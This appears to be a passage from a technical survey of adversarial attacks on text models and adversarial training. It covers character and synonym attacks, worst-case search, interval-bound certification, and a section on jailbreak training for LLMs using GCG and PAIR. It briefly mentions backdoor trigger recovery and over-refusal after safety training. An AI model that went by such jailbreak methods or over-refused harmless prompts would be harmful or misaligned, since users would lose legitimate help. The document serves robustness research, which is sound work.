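Suppose that only one slot can produce the worst text, that the whitespace test ranks it first, and that the edit is not a deletion. Charmer then finds the worst text even at n = 1. At ρ = 50, LEAF draws the right slot 21% of the time and the right character 57% of the time, so it finds the worst text about 12% of the time. LEAF draws independently, so it can repeat a slot or character. If each round drew 50 different ones, LEAF would find the worst text about 19% of the time.

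With ρ = 137, LEAF would use almost the same number of runs as Charmer at n = 1, but would find the worst text only 43% of the time. When the whitespace test works this well, going through the slots in order is a better use of 275 runs than drawing them at random. LEAF's advantage is that it can work with fewer runs.

The loss gap can be small even when the hit rate is only 12%. A typo often does harm by making an important word unrecognisable, and many other typos in that word may do nearly as much. Suppose the worst text changes a seven-letter word, which has 13 slots, counting its letters and the gaps between them. Suppose also that half of the characters, 30 in all, achieve at least 90% of the greatest possible rise in loss when written into any of these slots, and that the whitespace test ranks all 13 slots above the rest. LEAF then comes close if it tries any of those 30 characters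 in any of the 13 slots.

| ρ | Model runs | Finds the exact worst text | Achieves at least 90% of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.008% | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.03% | 9% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.7% | 47% |
| 20 | 40 | 2.6% | 71% |
| 50 | 100 | 12% | 96% |

At ρ = 50, the average rise in loss would be at least 86% of the maximum even if the other 4% of attacks did not raise the loss at all. The hit rate improves much later than the loss because a hit requires LEAF to draw one particular slot and one particular character. While ρ is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the chance of drawing both.

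This result depends mostly on the assumption about nearby typos. If only one character in one slot raised the loss, LEAF would achieve an average of only 12% of the possible rise. The loss gap at a given budget therefore has to be measured, because it depends on how many edits raise the loss almost as much as the worst one, and that number varies between models and sentences.

### LEAF compared with brute force

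Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured this for LEAF in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They used the first 100 texts of the AG-News test set and the text encoder of the CLIP model ViT-L/14. With one edit allowed, they ran LEAF with ρ set to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and compared the losses it found with those found by Charmer at n = 20 and by brute force. They made the comparison with and without the rule against new English words, and before and after fine-tuning the encoder with LEAF at ρ = 50.

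The loss was again the squared distance from the original encoder's vector for the clean text. This experiment therefore measures the loss gap directly, whereas the classifier comparisons counted only misclassified inputs.

In every case, increasing ρ brought LEAF's loss closer to the brute-force maximum, even after the encoder had been fine-tuned on the edits that LEAF finds. A larger ρ might not have helped on such a model, since training against HotFlip had made HotFlip miss a larger share of the breakable inputs.

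The result is more informative than the rise in Charmer's success with n, because LEAF's loss is not guaranteed to improve with ρ. A larger first round finds a slot where a space does more harm, but the best character for that slot may do less harm than the best one for another slot. On the toy review "bad", the whitespace test led LEAF away from the worst text, and more draws would have made this more likely. On CLIP, the improvement with ρ suggests that slots where a space does more harm are usually slots where other characters do too, even though the tokeniser ignores a space in some slots.

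Even with an unlimited ρ, LEAF might not reach the brute-force maximum, because after drawing every slot and every character it still keeps only the slot with the highest whitespace loss. It then behaves much like Charmer at n = 1, except that it cannot delete characters or properly test a slot that already holds a space. Closing the rest of the gap requires searching more than one slot, as Charmer does with a larger n.

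A fixed ρ also covers less of a longer text. In the sentence with 214 slots, 50 draws have a 21% chance of including any given slot. AG-News texts can be as long as 844 characters, which gives 1,689 slots and lowers the chance to 3%. A long text may have more harmful slots, which would partly offset the lower coverage, but an average over 100 texts can hide a larger gap on the longest ones.

The researchers also measured the losses that Charmer found at n = 20 on AG-News for three encoder sizes. These losses are lower bounds on the exact worst-case losses for the same texts.

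| Encoder | Fine-tuned with LEAF | Loss on clean text | Highest loss found, no new English words | Highest loss found, any edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | No | 0.0 | 58.4 | 82.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Yes | 6.8 | 23.6 | 41.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | No | 0.0 | 73.4 | 111.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | Yes | 13.3 | 40.7 | 76.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | No | 0.0 | 112.3 | 175.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | Yes | 18.8 | 66.0 | 121.6 |

A gap is easier to judge as a share of the rise in loss from clean text. The original encoder has no loss on clean text because the loss compares it with itself, whereas the fine-tuned ViT-L/14 encoder starts at 6.8. An attack that fell 5 short of the losses in the last column would miss 6% of the rise on the original ViT-L/14 encoder and 14% on the fine-tuned one. Comparing raw gaps before and after training would hide this difference. Raw gaps are also hard to compare between encoders of different sizes,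 since larger ones have higher losses, possibly because their vectors have more dimensions.

The rule against new words also matters. With it, the highest loss that Charmer found on the original ViT-L/14 encoder was 29% lower. Comparing an attack under this rule with brute force over all edits would probably show a large gap, even if the attack searched its smaller set of allowed edits perfectly.

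On ViT-L/14, fine-tuning lowered both the brute-force maximum and the loss that Charmer found. Training on LEAF's edits therefore reduced the worst case itself and did not just make harmful edits harder for LEAF to find.

### When a curve flattens without a ceiling

Most studies of attack budgets have no exact worst case to compare with. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) plots the number of successful attacks against the number of model runs allowed. Its attack swaps words for synonyms and records how much each swap lowers the model's confidence. When a word comes up again in a later text, a statistical test selects the swaps that have worked best, and the attack tries at most about 30% of the candidates.

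When the limit on model runs per text was low, BufferSearch found several times as many successful attacks on BERT as two older synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. The three success rates converged as the limit rose. The limits ranged from 30 to 750 runs per text for short film reviews (the MR dataset) and from 100 to 2,500 for IMDB and Yelp.

The results with no limit on model runs are evidence against all three having found nearly everything there was to find.

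| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler: accuracy / runs | PWWS: accuracy / runs | BufferSearch: accuracy / runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 90.4 | 9.5 / 144.7 | 18.5 / 285.2 | 10.5 / 86.3 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 0.6 / 502.1 | 7.8 / 1,811.7 | 1.9 / 347.4 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 11.2 / 693.8 | 13.5 / 3,240.5 | 11.7 / 501.6 |

PWWS used the most runs on every dataset and left the highest accuracy. On MR, it left accuracy at 18.5%, while TextFooler lowered it to 9.5%. Some of this difference may come from the synonyms each attack allows. BufferSearch and TextFooler make a cleaner comparison because Lv and colleagues built the synonym lists for both attacks in a similar way. BufferSearch still left accuracy 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than TextFooler did, so it probably missed some texts that could be broken with the same synonyms.

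These attacks go through a ranked list of words and stop when they reach the end. On MR, they used an average of 86 to 285 runs, so they rarely reached the limit of 750. Their curves had to flatten once most attacks had finished, whether or not breakable texts remained. The greedy attack that Liu and colleagues compared with local search also worked this way, so allowing it more runs would not have closed the gap, because it had no further candidates to try.

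Agreement between attacks is also weak evidence if they search in similar ways. BufferSearch ranks words by TextFooler's method, and both then choose and keep the best synonym for each word in turn. Both attacks could miss an error that occurs only when two swaps that seem harmless on their own are made together.

Random sampling never runs out of candidates, but its curve can flatten too. Suppose 100 texts are breakable and each has 13,054 possible edits. In 60 of the texts, 5% of the edits succeed. In the other 40, only one edit does. The expected results are:

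| Random draws per text | Breakable texts found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24 |
| 50 | 56 |
| 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 61 |
| 400 | 61 |
| 13,054 | 85 |

Going from 100 to 400 draws, the attack finds about one more breakable text. Someone who stopped at 400 would see what looks like a plateau at 61 of the 100 breakable texts and miss the other 39. Even 13,054 draws would find only 85, because many draws repeat earlier ones. Exhaustive search with the same number of runs would find all 100.

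Leaving out failed attempts can make an attack look more efficient than it is, because those attempts often use the most model runs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), which proposes two ways to find the important words with fewer runs, focuses on successful attacks. If an attack succeeds on 90 texts with 100 runs each and fails on 10 others after 2,000 runs each, the average is 100 runs for the successes and 290 overall.

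*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on decision-making models, uses the average over all completed searches, including failures. Jev, the model under attack, can give different decisions for identical requests, so an attack that makes more attempts may succeed more often by luck alone. To check for this, the researchers submitted each unchanged request eight times. Some decisions changed, but in every group of texts this happened less often than under the combined attacks. Charmer had the highest success rate in all four groups where they ran the full set of eight text-editing attacks, but without exhaustive search its distance from the worst case remains unknown.

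## Whether a better inner search trains a more robust model

An attack that misses the worst text can overstate a model's robustness in a test, but it may still be good enough for training. During training, the attack is run on the same text many times as the model changes, so a failure missed once may be found later. Even if one search finds only the tenth-worst typo, lowering the loss on that typo may also lower it on the worst one. Whether it does depends partly on mathematics and partly on how models generalise from one typo to another.

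### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the exact worst-case loss on one text:

φ(θ) = max over S′ ∈ B(S, k) of L(θ, S′, y).

Training requires the gradient of φ with respect to θ. By Danskin's theorem, if a single text S* has the highest loss, this gradient equals the gradient of the loss on S* with S* held fixed, even though a change in θ can also change which text is the worst. The training program can therefore run the search, treat S* as an ordinary training example and take a gradient step.

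For text, the perturbation set is finite, so if S* has a strictly higher loss than every other member, it still has the highest loss after a small enough change in θ. Near the current θ, φ therefore equals the loss on S*.

The standard theorem requires the loss to vary smoothly with θ, a condition that ReLU networks do not quite satisfy. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version that covers these networks, but that version still requires at least one exact maximiser.

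### Texts that tie for the worst

If a single text maximises the loss and the gradient there is not zero, that gradient gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the same holds at any exact maximiser, but when several texts tie, a step along the gradient of one of them can raise the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes this point to *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), by Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues.

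Suppose a model has two parameters, and two altered texts, A and B, both have a loss of 1.0. The gradient is (2, 1) on A and (−1, 1) on B. The table gives the losses after a downhill step of 0.1 times the gradient, treating both losses as linear.

| Gradient used | Change in parameters | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B's | (0.1, −0.1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
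| ⅓ of A's + ⅔ of B's | (0, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Following either gradient alone lowers the loss on one text but raises it on the other, so the worst-case loss rises. The weighted average lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, collects several adversarial examples and looks for the weighting that gives the steepest descent.

Exact ties between texts with different gradients should be rare, but near-ties cause similar problems because a training step has a finite length. If B's loss starts at 0.95, the step along A's gradient raises it to 1.05, which is worse than the original 1.0. A step a tenth as long would lower the worst-case loss to 0.96. Near-ties probably do little harm when both texts misspell the same word, since their gradients are likely to be similar.

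An exact search that returns only the highest-loss text has this problem as much as a greedy attack does. Enumeration could help because it computes the loss on every text in the set, which identifies all the texts with nearly the highest loss. None of the training runs described below combine gradients this way.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem that requires the loss to be convex in the parameters. Ties matter less under this condition because each tied gradient is a valid subgradient of φ. A single step can still raise φ, but a long series of shrinking steps converges to the minimum. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

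### What an inexact search trains

When the search misses the worst text, Danskin's theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations. Mądry and colleagues note that if the attack finds the maximum over part of the perturbation set, the gradient there is the right one for training against an attacker confined to that part. The theorem does not establish whether this training also protects the model against a stronger attacker, which is a question of generalisation.

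The text found by a weak attack can also provide almost no training signal. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* has an example in which the gradient at the wrong point is zero, so training cannot proceed although the worst-case loss is high. The usual classification loss can cause a similar problem because its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If the attack returns a text with p = 0.99 while the worst text has p = 0.2, the factor is 0.01 instead of 0.8, and the training step is likely to be far smaller.

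Suppose that each time the program visits a training example, it draws K perturbed texts at random and trains on the one with the highest loss. On average, this lowers the expected highest loss among K draws, which is the average loss over the perturbation set when K = 1 and approaches the exact worst-case loss as K grows. Random search will eventually draw any text that stays harmful, while HotFlip can miss the same harmful typo on every visit as long as its estimate stays wrong. A random search may therefore produce a more robust model than one would expect from its success rate as an attack.

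For images, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but reports that training still works well, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. For text, LEAF is the most direct test, because a single setting adjusts its search from a random edit to a fairly thorough attack.

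### LEAF's objective and results

CLIP places texts and images in a shared space of vectors, and other systems, such as image generators, take its text vectors as input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues wanted a more robust text encoder that would work in those systems without retraining them. They therefore trained it to reproduce the old encoder's vectors even when the text contains typos:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over S′ of ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′)‖²

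Here f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, f_θ is the new encoder, and S′ ranges over the permitted edits of caption Sᵢ. If the maximum is small, the new encoder maps every permitted misspelling of a caption close to the vector that the other systems already handle well.

One experiment compared four inner searches by training ViT-B-32, a small CLIP model, for one epoch with each, using three random seeds per search. Each trained model was then tested on AG-News, where each text got the label of the most similar picture from a set with one picture per topic. Charmer with n = 20 then attacked the texts with one edit each.

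| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Charmer | Standard deviation | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, n = 20 | 76.70 | 60.17 | 0.31 | 118.19 |
| Charmer, n = 1 | 76.37 | 60.20 | 0.37 | 15.17 |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 76.63 | 59.80 | 0.37 | 3.23 |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 76.87 | 58.30 | 0.29 | 1.83 |

Trying every character in 20 slots instead of one made no measurable difference to the trained model. LEAF with ρ = 50 came within 0.4 points of Charmer, which is about the size of the variation between seeds. The drop to 58.30 at ρ = 20 is much larger than that variation, so search quality mattered at the low end. Raising ρ from 20 to 50 added 1.5 points and took 1.4 seconds more per batch. Switching from there to Charmer with n = 20 added at most 0.4 points and took another 115 seconds per batch.

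The training set had 80,000 captions, or 625 batches. At these speeds, generating the attacks for one epoch takes 34 minutes with LEAF at ρ = 50 and more than 20 hours with Charmer at n = 20. LEAF could attack the captions for 36 epochs in the time Charmer needs for one, so comparing the searches after equal numbers of epochs understates LEAF's practical advantage.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then trained a larger model, ViT-L/14, for 30 epochs with different values of ρ, under the rule against new English words. They tested it on AG-News as before, and on retrieval, in which the model must find the picture that belongs to a caption. In the retrieval test, the attacker could make two edits to pull the caption's vector towards an unrelated sentence, such as one about a man kicking a stray dog. The last column averages the results for three such sentences.

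| ρ in training | AG-News accuracy under Charmer | Gain | Correct picture ranked first under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text training | 44.5 | | 30.5 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 9.9 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 56.9 | 12.4 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 58.6 | 14.1 | 38.6 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 15.4 | 39.7 |
| 20 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 39.7 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

Random edits alone (ρ = 1) produced 53% of the largest gain on AG-News and 60% of the largest gain in retrieval. Training on ordinary typos evidently helps against the worst ones too.

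Each extra point of accuracy takes more model runs than the last. On AG-News, accuracy rose by about 1.6 points on average each time ρ doubled, so the next gain of that size needed twice as many runs. But the gains had not clearly levelled off by ρ = 50, since raising ρ from 20 to 50 added 2.5 points. Nobody trained ViT-L/14 with Charmer or brute force, so the highest accuracy this model could reach with a better search is unknown. In retrieval, ρ = 2 already achieved most of the gain, and the later differences are small and uneven.

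All of these accuracies come from Charmer, so they are upper bounds on exact robust accuracy. This matters most for the closest comparison, a 0.4-point difference, because the encoders trained with Charmer were also tested with it. If Charmer misses slightly more failures on those encoders than on LEAF's, the difference could disappear or reverse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used brute force to compare one encoder before and after training, but not to compare encoders trained with different searches.

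### Training methods compared by exact accuracy

Huang and colleagues compared training methods by exact robust accuracy. On their character model for film reviews, this accuracy ranged from 10.3% after ordinary training to 73.1% after training on a provable bound. The next table gives the gains over ordinary training on all three of their tasks, in percentage points.

| Task | Random edits | HotFlip | Provable bound |
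|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, 3 typos | 3.4 | 15.5 | 62.8 |
| SST words, 3 synonyms | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| AG News characters, 2 typos | 6.9 | 16.5 | 22.0 |

HotFlip's search missed many failures, but training with random edits still achieved only 22% to 42% of the gain from training with HotFlip, depending on the task. In LEAF, random edits achieved a larger share, 53% of the best result. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and only one is based on enumeration. Random sampling may also do worse with three typos, because three random typos are unlikely to be a damaging combination.

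The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. Under HotFlip, the HotFlip-trained film-review model scored 74.9% and the bound-trained one 73.1%, but enumeration breaks the HotFlip-trained model almost three times as often across all inputs.

Training against HotFlip can lower the loss that HotFlip finds while the true worst-case loss stays high. Training can instead minimize a bound that is never below the worst-case loss, so pushing the bound down far enough must lower the worst case too. This explains how the bound could succeed where HotFlip failed, but the 62.8-point gain does not measure the value of an exact search, because the training runs differed in other ways. The bound-based runs gradually shifted weight from the clean loss to the worst-case loss until the latter had three quarters of the weight, while the HotFlip runs weighted the two equally. Training on the bound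 also changed the network itself, because a model can lower the bound by becoming easier to verify. Clean accuracy on the film reviews fell from 79.8% to 74.2%.

The evidence lacks a model trained with exhaustive search as its inner search, though this would be feasible for small sets. With one typo, the largest set for a film-review sentence has 206 texts, so exhaustive search would need about twice as many model runs as LEAF at ρ = 50. With one synonym, the largest set has only 49 texts. Training the same network separately with random edits, HotFlip and exhaustive search, then testing each version on every text in each test sentence's set, would isolate the effect of the search.

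### Fresh attacks, stale attacks and random ones

Ivgi and Berant came close to that experiment on one dataset. They trained models against synonym swaps found by random sampling, TextFooler or their own best-first search, using each method offline or online. Offline training attacks a finished model once, adds the altered texts to the training data and trains a new model. Online training attacks the current model at every step, so half of each batch is newly altered text.

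They measured robust accuracy by attacking each text with both TextFooler and best-first search, allowing 2,000 model runs for each. The results are averages over three runs. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| Offline, 12 random versions | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5× |
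| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56× |
| Offline, best-first | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60× |
| Online, best of 1,000 random | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249× |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58× |
| Online, best-first | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271× |

On IMDB, the same best-first search gave 54.3% offline and 78.9% online. Danskin's theorem suggests why, since it requires the worst text under the current θ, and an offline attack supplies the worst text for an earlier version of the model. Refreshing the attack made far more difference than improving it, as replacing TextFooler with best-first search offline gained only 5.3 points. Offline attacks also did worse on IMDB than adding 12 random versions of each text, which requires no search and took about a fifth of the time. The runs with random versions also added more altered texts, so variety may explain part of their advantage.

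The SST-2 experiment comes closest to testing exact search. Ivgi and Berant allowed few swaps in these short sentences, and the average perturbation set has only about 28 texts. A thousand random draws from a set of that size will almost certainly include the worst text, and would do so more than 99% of the time even if the set held 200. Online random training on SST-2 was therefore close to training with exact maximisation. It reached 84.9%, compared with 84.2% for training on 12 random versions chosen without running the model. On sets this small, the almost exact search gained very little over random edits, a difference of about six of the 872 test sentences.

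The sets for IMDB are far larger, at an estimated 10⁶⁴ texts, and there the better search seems to help. For nearly the same training time, training with best-first search beat training with random sampling by 10.4 points. But the test also used best-first search, which favours the model trained with it. Ivgi and Berant therefore also tested the IMDB models with each attack separately, including a genetic attack that none of the models had trained against, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best texts.

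| Online training | Accuracy under random sampling | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 70.2 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Random sampling | 87.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| TextFooler | 81.1 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Best-first | 87.0 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.9 |

The model trained with best-first search did at least as well as the others under every attack, so its advantage does not come entirely from the choice of test attack. But its lead over the randomly trained model falls from 10.5 points under best-first search to 2.3 under the genetic attack. Enumeration is impossible here, and both models' true accuracies may be lower than those measured under any attack, so the true difference could be anywhere from well below 2 points to more than 10.

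TextFooler shows the same weakness as HotFlip. On the ordinary model, it lowered accuracy to 70.2%, compared with 73.1% for random sampling. On the model trained against TextFooler, random sampling was stronger, lowering accuracy to 81.1%, compared with 84.2% for TextFooler. Training had removed a larger share of the failures that TextFooler finds than of the others.

### When a stronger search finds the wrong edits

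A better search brings training closer to its stated objective, which helps only if the objective is right. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped the rule against new English words, a stronger search made their CLIP text encoder more robust on AG-News but reduced image classification accuracy. CLIP classifies an ImageNet photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so changes to the text encoder affect image classification.

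| ρ in training | AG-News under attack, with the rule | Without | ImageNet accuracy, with the rule | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 58.6 | 62.9 | 74.8 | 72.0 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 74.8 | 70.1 |
| 20 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 65.5 |

Without the rule, an edit can turn "bear" into "beer", and the objective then pulls the beer caption towards the old vector for the bear caption. Edits that change the meaning move the vector a long way and so have a high loss, which makes a more thorough search more likely to select them. Random edits seldom produce a real word, which probably explains why ρ = 1 did no harm. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that the vectors for ten ImageNet captions moved closer together as ρ increased, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

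The AG-News attack could create new words, so training without the rule matched the test better. Even at ρ = 10, it gave more robustness than training with the rule at ρ = 50, so matching the permitted edits helped more than a fivefold increase in search.

Training BERT with Charmer shows more clearly how narrow the protection can be. In the paper that introduced Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 for one epoch, allowing one character edit and using five random seeds. They used the TRADES objective, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when changing the text changes the prediction. For comparison, they trained other models with TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces words.

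| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of character attacks (%) | Success of word attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| With TextGrad | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Charmer training raised accuracy under the character attack from about 33% to about 69%, after allowing for the lower clean accuracy. It did not help against word replacements. TextGrad training did, but it left the model slightly more vulnerable to typos. The character attack in the test was Charmer itself, so some of the improvement may come from failures becoming harder for Charmer to find. The experiment also did not include training against a weaker character attack, so it does not show how much of the gain required Charmer's thorough search.

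### Inner searches in 2026

Recent work on larger models uses a search that needs little compute in training and a much stronger one in testing. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and reward models, which score language models' answers. In training, they altered each text in a single step, with a simple string edit, a HotFlip token swap or an inserted sentence. In testing, they used a beam search that tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 candidates in total.

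Their penalty for an altered text is the square of its increase in score over the original, or zero if the score does not rise. When the search fails to raise the score, the penalty therefore provides no training signal, even if another edit would have raised the score a great deal. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns about this zero gradient.

Single-step training still helped, though unevenly. HotFlip training reduced the success rate of HotFlip attacks on reward models from 95.3% to 68.3%. On retrievers, the success rate stayed at 100%, but the attacks needed 18.4 steps on average instead of 16.2. Training retrievers on simple string edits, which need no gradients, raised the average to 20.3 steps. Training with HotFlip's gradient-guided search therefore protected retrievers less than training on string edits did, even against HotFlip attacks, although it protected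 rerankers and reward models more.

Tamber and colleagues also varied the attack budget and warn that a small budget can make robustness look misleadingly strong. Their main text does not compare either search with an exact maximum. Such a comparison would be practical for some edits in the training step. A 500-character passage has at most about 71,000 versions within one character edit, assuming a 70-character alphabet, so one could enumerate them for a sample of passages. But swapping a single token in a 100-token passage, with a vocabulary of 30,000, allows about 3 million versions.

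For language models that refuse harmful requests, the exact maximum cannot be computed, because the attacker may rephrase a request in any way that keeps its intent and there is no finite list to try. The model also samples its answers at random, so even the loss for one prompt is an estimate. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the inner search with a pool of existing attacks, including GCG, which uses gradients to help swap tokens, and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. The method rebuilds the pool against the current model in every round, making about 228,000 attempts and keeping only the successful prompts. Distributional Adversarial Training, which the paper uses as a comparison, widens the search by using a diffusion language model to generate new harmful prompts before looking for small changes to each.

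Akhondzadeh and colleagues' main innovation is in the outer step. Earlier methods train the model to give a set refusal to each attacked prompt. Their method lets the model answer the attacked prompt and trains it, token by token, towards what a frozen copy would say if it saw the original request. At least one attack succeeded on 14 of 100 test behaviours with their version of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 44 with the version trained by Distributional Adversarial Training. The outer step may not explain the whole difference, because their training pool contained most of the attacks used in the test. Much of the difference came from PAIR, an attack in that pool, which had a success rate of 3% against their version and 35% against the other.

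They state that zero successes for GCG or PAIR mean only that the search found nothing, and that other random choices or a longer search might succeed. Attacks can also have a low success rate because the model refuses too much. Their Qwen model complied with 31% of a set of harmless prompts after training, down from 84% before. In a separate run on Llama-3-8B with set refusals, no attack succeeded on the training behaviours after three rounds, but the model complied with only 3.6% of the harmless prompts.

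## What can be known when the set is too large to enumerate

Exhaustive search is practical for at most one edit if the attacker may use any character, and for at most two to five if tight rules govern which characters or words may replace which. Beyond that, researchers can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, build the model so that a huge number of texts reduces to a few distinct inputs, or compare imperfect attacks with each other. Each of these methods gives less information than enumeration, and they fail in different circumstances.

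### How fast the sets grow

The table gives the size of the largest perturbation set in each test set. The counts for synonyms and keyboard typos come from Huang and colleagues, and those for free character edits come from the certification paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Entries marked "about" are estimates that extend these counts.

| Permitted edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
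| Synonyms, SST | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Keyboard typos, SST | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| Keyboard typos, AG News | 722 | 260,282 | about 62 million |
| Any character edit, SST-2 | 33,742 | about 570 million | about 6 trillion |
| Any character edit, AG-News | 85,686 | about 4 billion | about 100 trillion |

The largest SST typo set belongs to a sentence with 205 replaceable characters. Allowing a fourth typo would increase that set from 1.4 million to about 73 million, and Huang and colleagues stopped at three. The synonym sets are much smaller, so they could allow up to five substitutions.

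Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical when character edits are unrestricted. Checking every one-edit version of an AG-News text took at least 15 seconds. A text with 30,000 one-edit versions has roughly 450 million two-edit versions, so the same network would need more than two and a half days to check them all.

Some attacks limit how each word may change but not how many words may change. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. The median IMDB review then has 10³¹ versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹. Checking every version of the median review at a million a second would take more than 10¹⁷ years. Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word, which gives even "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 versions.

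### Why a close match at one edit does not carry over

Charmer found nearly every breakable text at one edit, but it may do worse at two or three, where it tries a much smaller share of the possible texts. In a sentence with 214 slots and 61 options for each, Charmer with n = 20 tries 11% of all single edits. With two edits, it runs the model on about 2,870 of roughly 86 million possible texts, or about one in 30,000.

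This matters when edits do harm only in combination, as in the "dull, slow film" example, because a one-edit comparison does not test combinations. An attack could score perfectly on that comparison and still miss most of the damaging pairs.

Exact robust accuracy at one edit is an upper bound on exact robust accuracy at two, because every text within one edit is also within two. On the best AG-News network that bound is 62.07%, but Charmer's two-edit attack already gives a tighter one by lowering accuracy to 46.47%.

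Token suffixes are even harder to enumerate. Attacks on language models often search for the string of tokens that works best when added to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes. Changing a single token of a finished suffix gives only about a million variants, which a tester could enumerate given enough time. That would show whether any single change improves the suffix, but a much better suffix might differ in all 20 places. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports on a search for the trigger phrases behind a model's planted misbehaviour. The phrases it found worked about 99% of the time, but it recovered the planted ones only slightly more often than a baseline did (17% against 14%).

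Paraphrases have no finite list at all, so a tester can enumerate only the rewordings that someone has already generated.

### Interval bounds

A certificate replaces the search with a calculation that covers every permitted text at once. The exact robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

Interval bounds are the most common way to get such a certificate for text. The program computes lower and upper bounds on each number inside the network that hold for every permitted text. It starts with the word vectors and works forward layer by layer to each label's score. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted text can change the prediction.

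The ranges are usually too wide because they include vectors that belong to no allowed word. Suppose the attacker may swap "film" for "movie", and the vectors are (2, 5) for "film" and (3, 1) for "movie". The first number then ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 5. If the loss is the sum of the two numbers minus 7.5, it is −0.5 for "film" and −3.5 for "movie". Both are negative, so both words are safe. But the ranges also allow the vector (3, 5), which belongs to neither word and has a loss of 0.5. The calculation therefore can't certify the text, even though it is robust. Each further layer can add more impossible combinations.

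Separate ranges for each position would ignore a limit on the number of edits, because they would allow the attacker to change every position at once. To account for the limit, Huang and colleagues compute the shift that each single typo causes in the sentence's vectors and multiply it by the number of typos allowed. If three are allowed, any combination of three typos is the average of three tripled shifts, so it lies inside the region the tripled shifts span. The program runs the first layer on each tripled single typo and takes the ranges from the outputs. For the largest SST sentence, this requires 206 first-layer computations instead of 1,436,026 full model runs.

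The gap between the upper and lower bounds on worst-case accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model was trained. Jia and colleagues measured both bounds for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using a genetic attack for the upper bound.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random synonym swaps | 35.2 | 0.3 |
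| On the interval bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The last network's exact robust accuracy lies between 74.2%, the certified lower bound, and 75.0%, its accuracy under the genetic attack, so the attack overstated it by at most 0.8 points. These bounds are nearly as good as an exhaustive check, which no computer could run on sets this large. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

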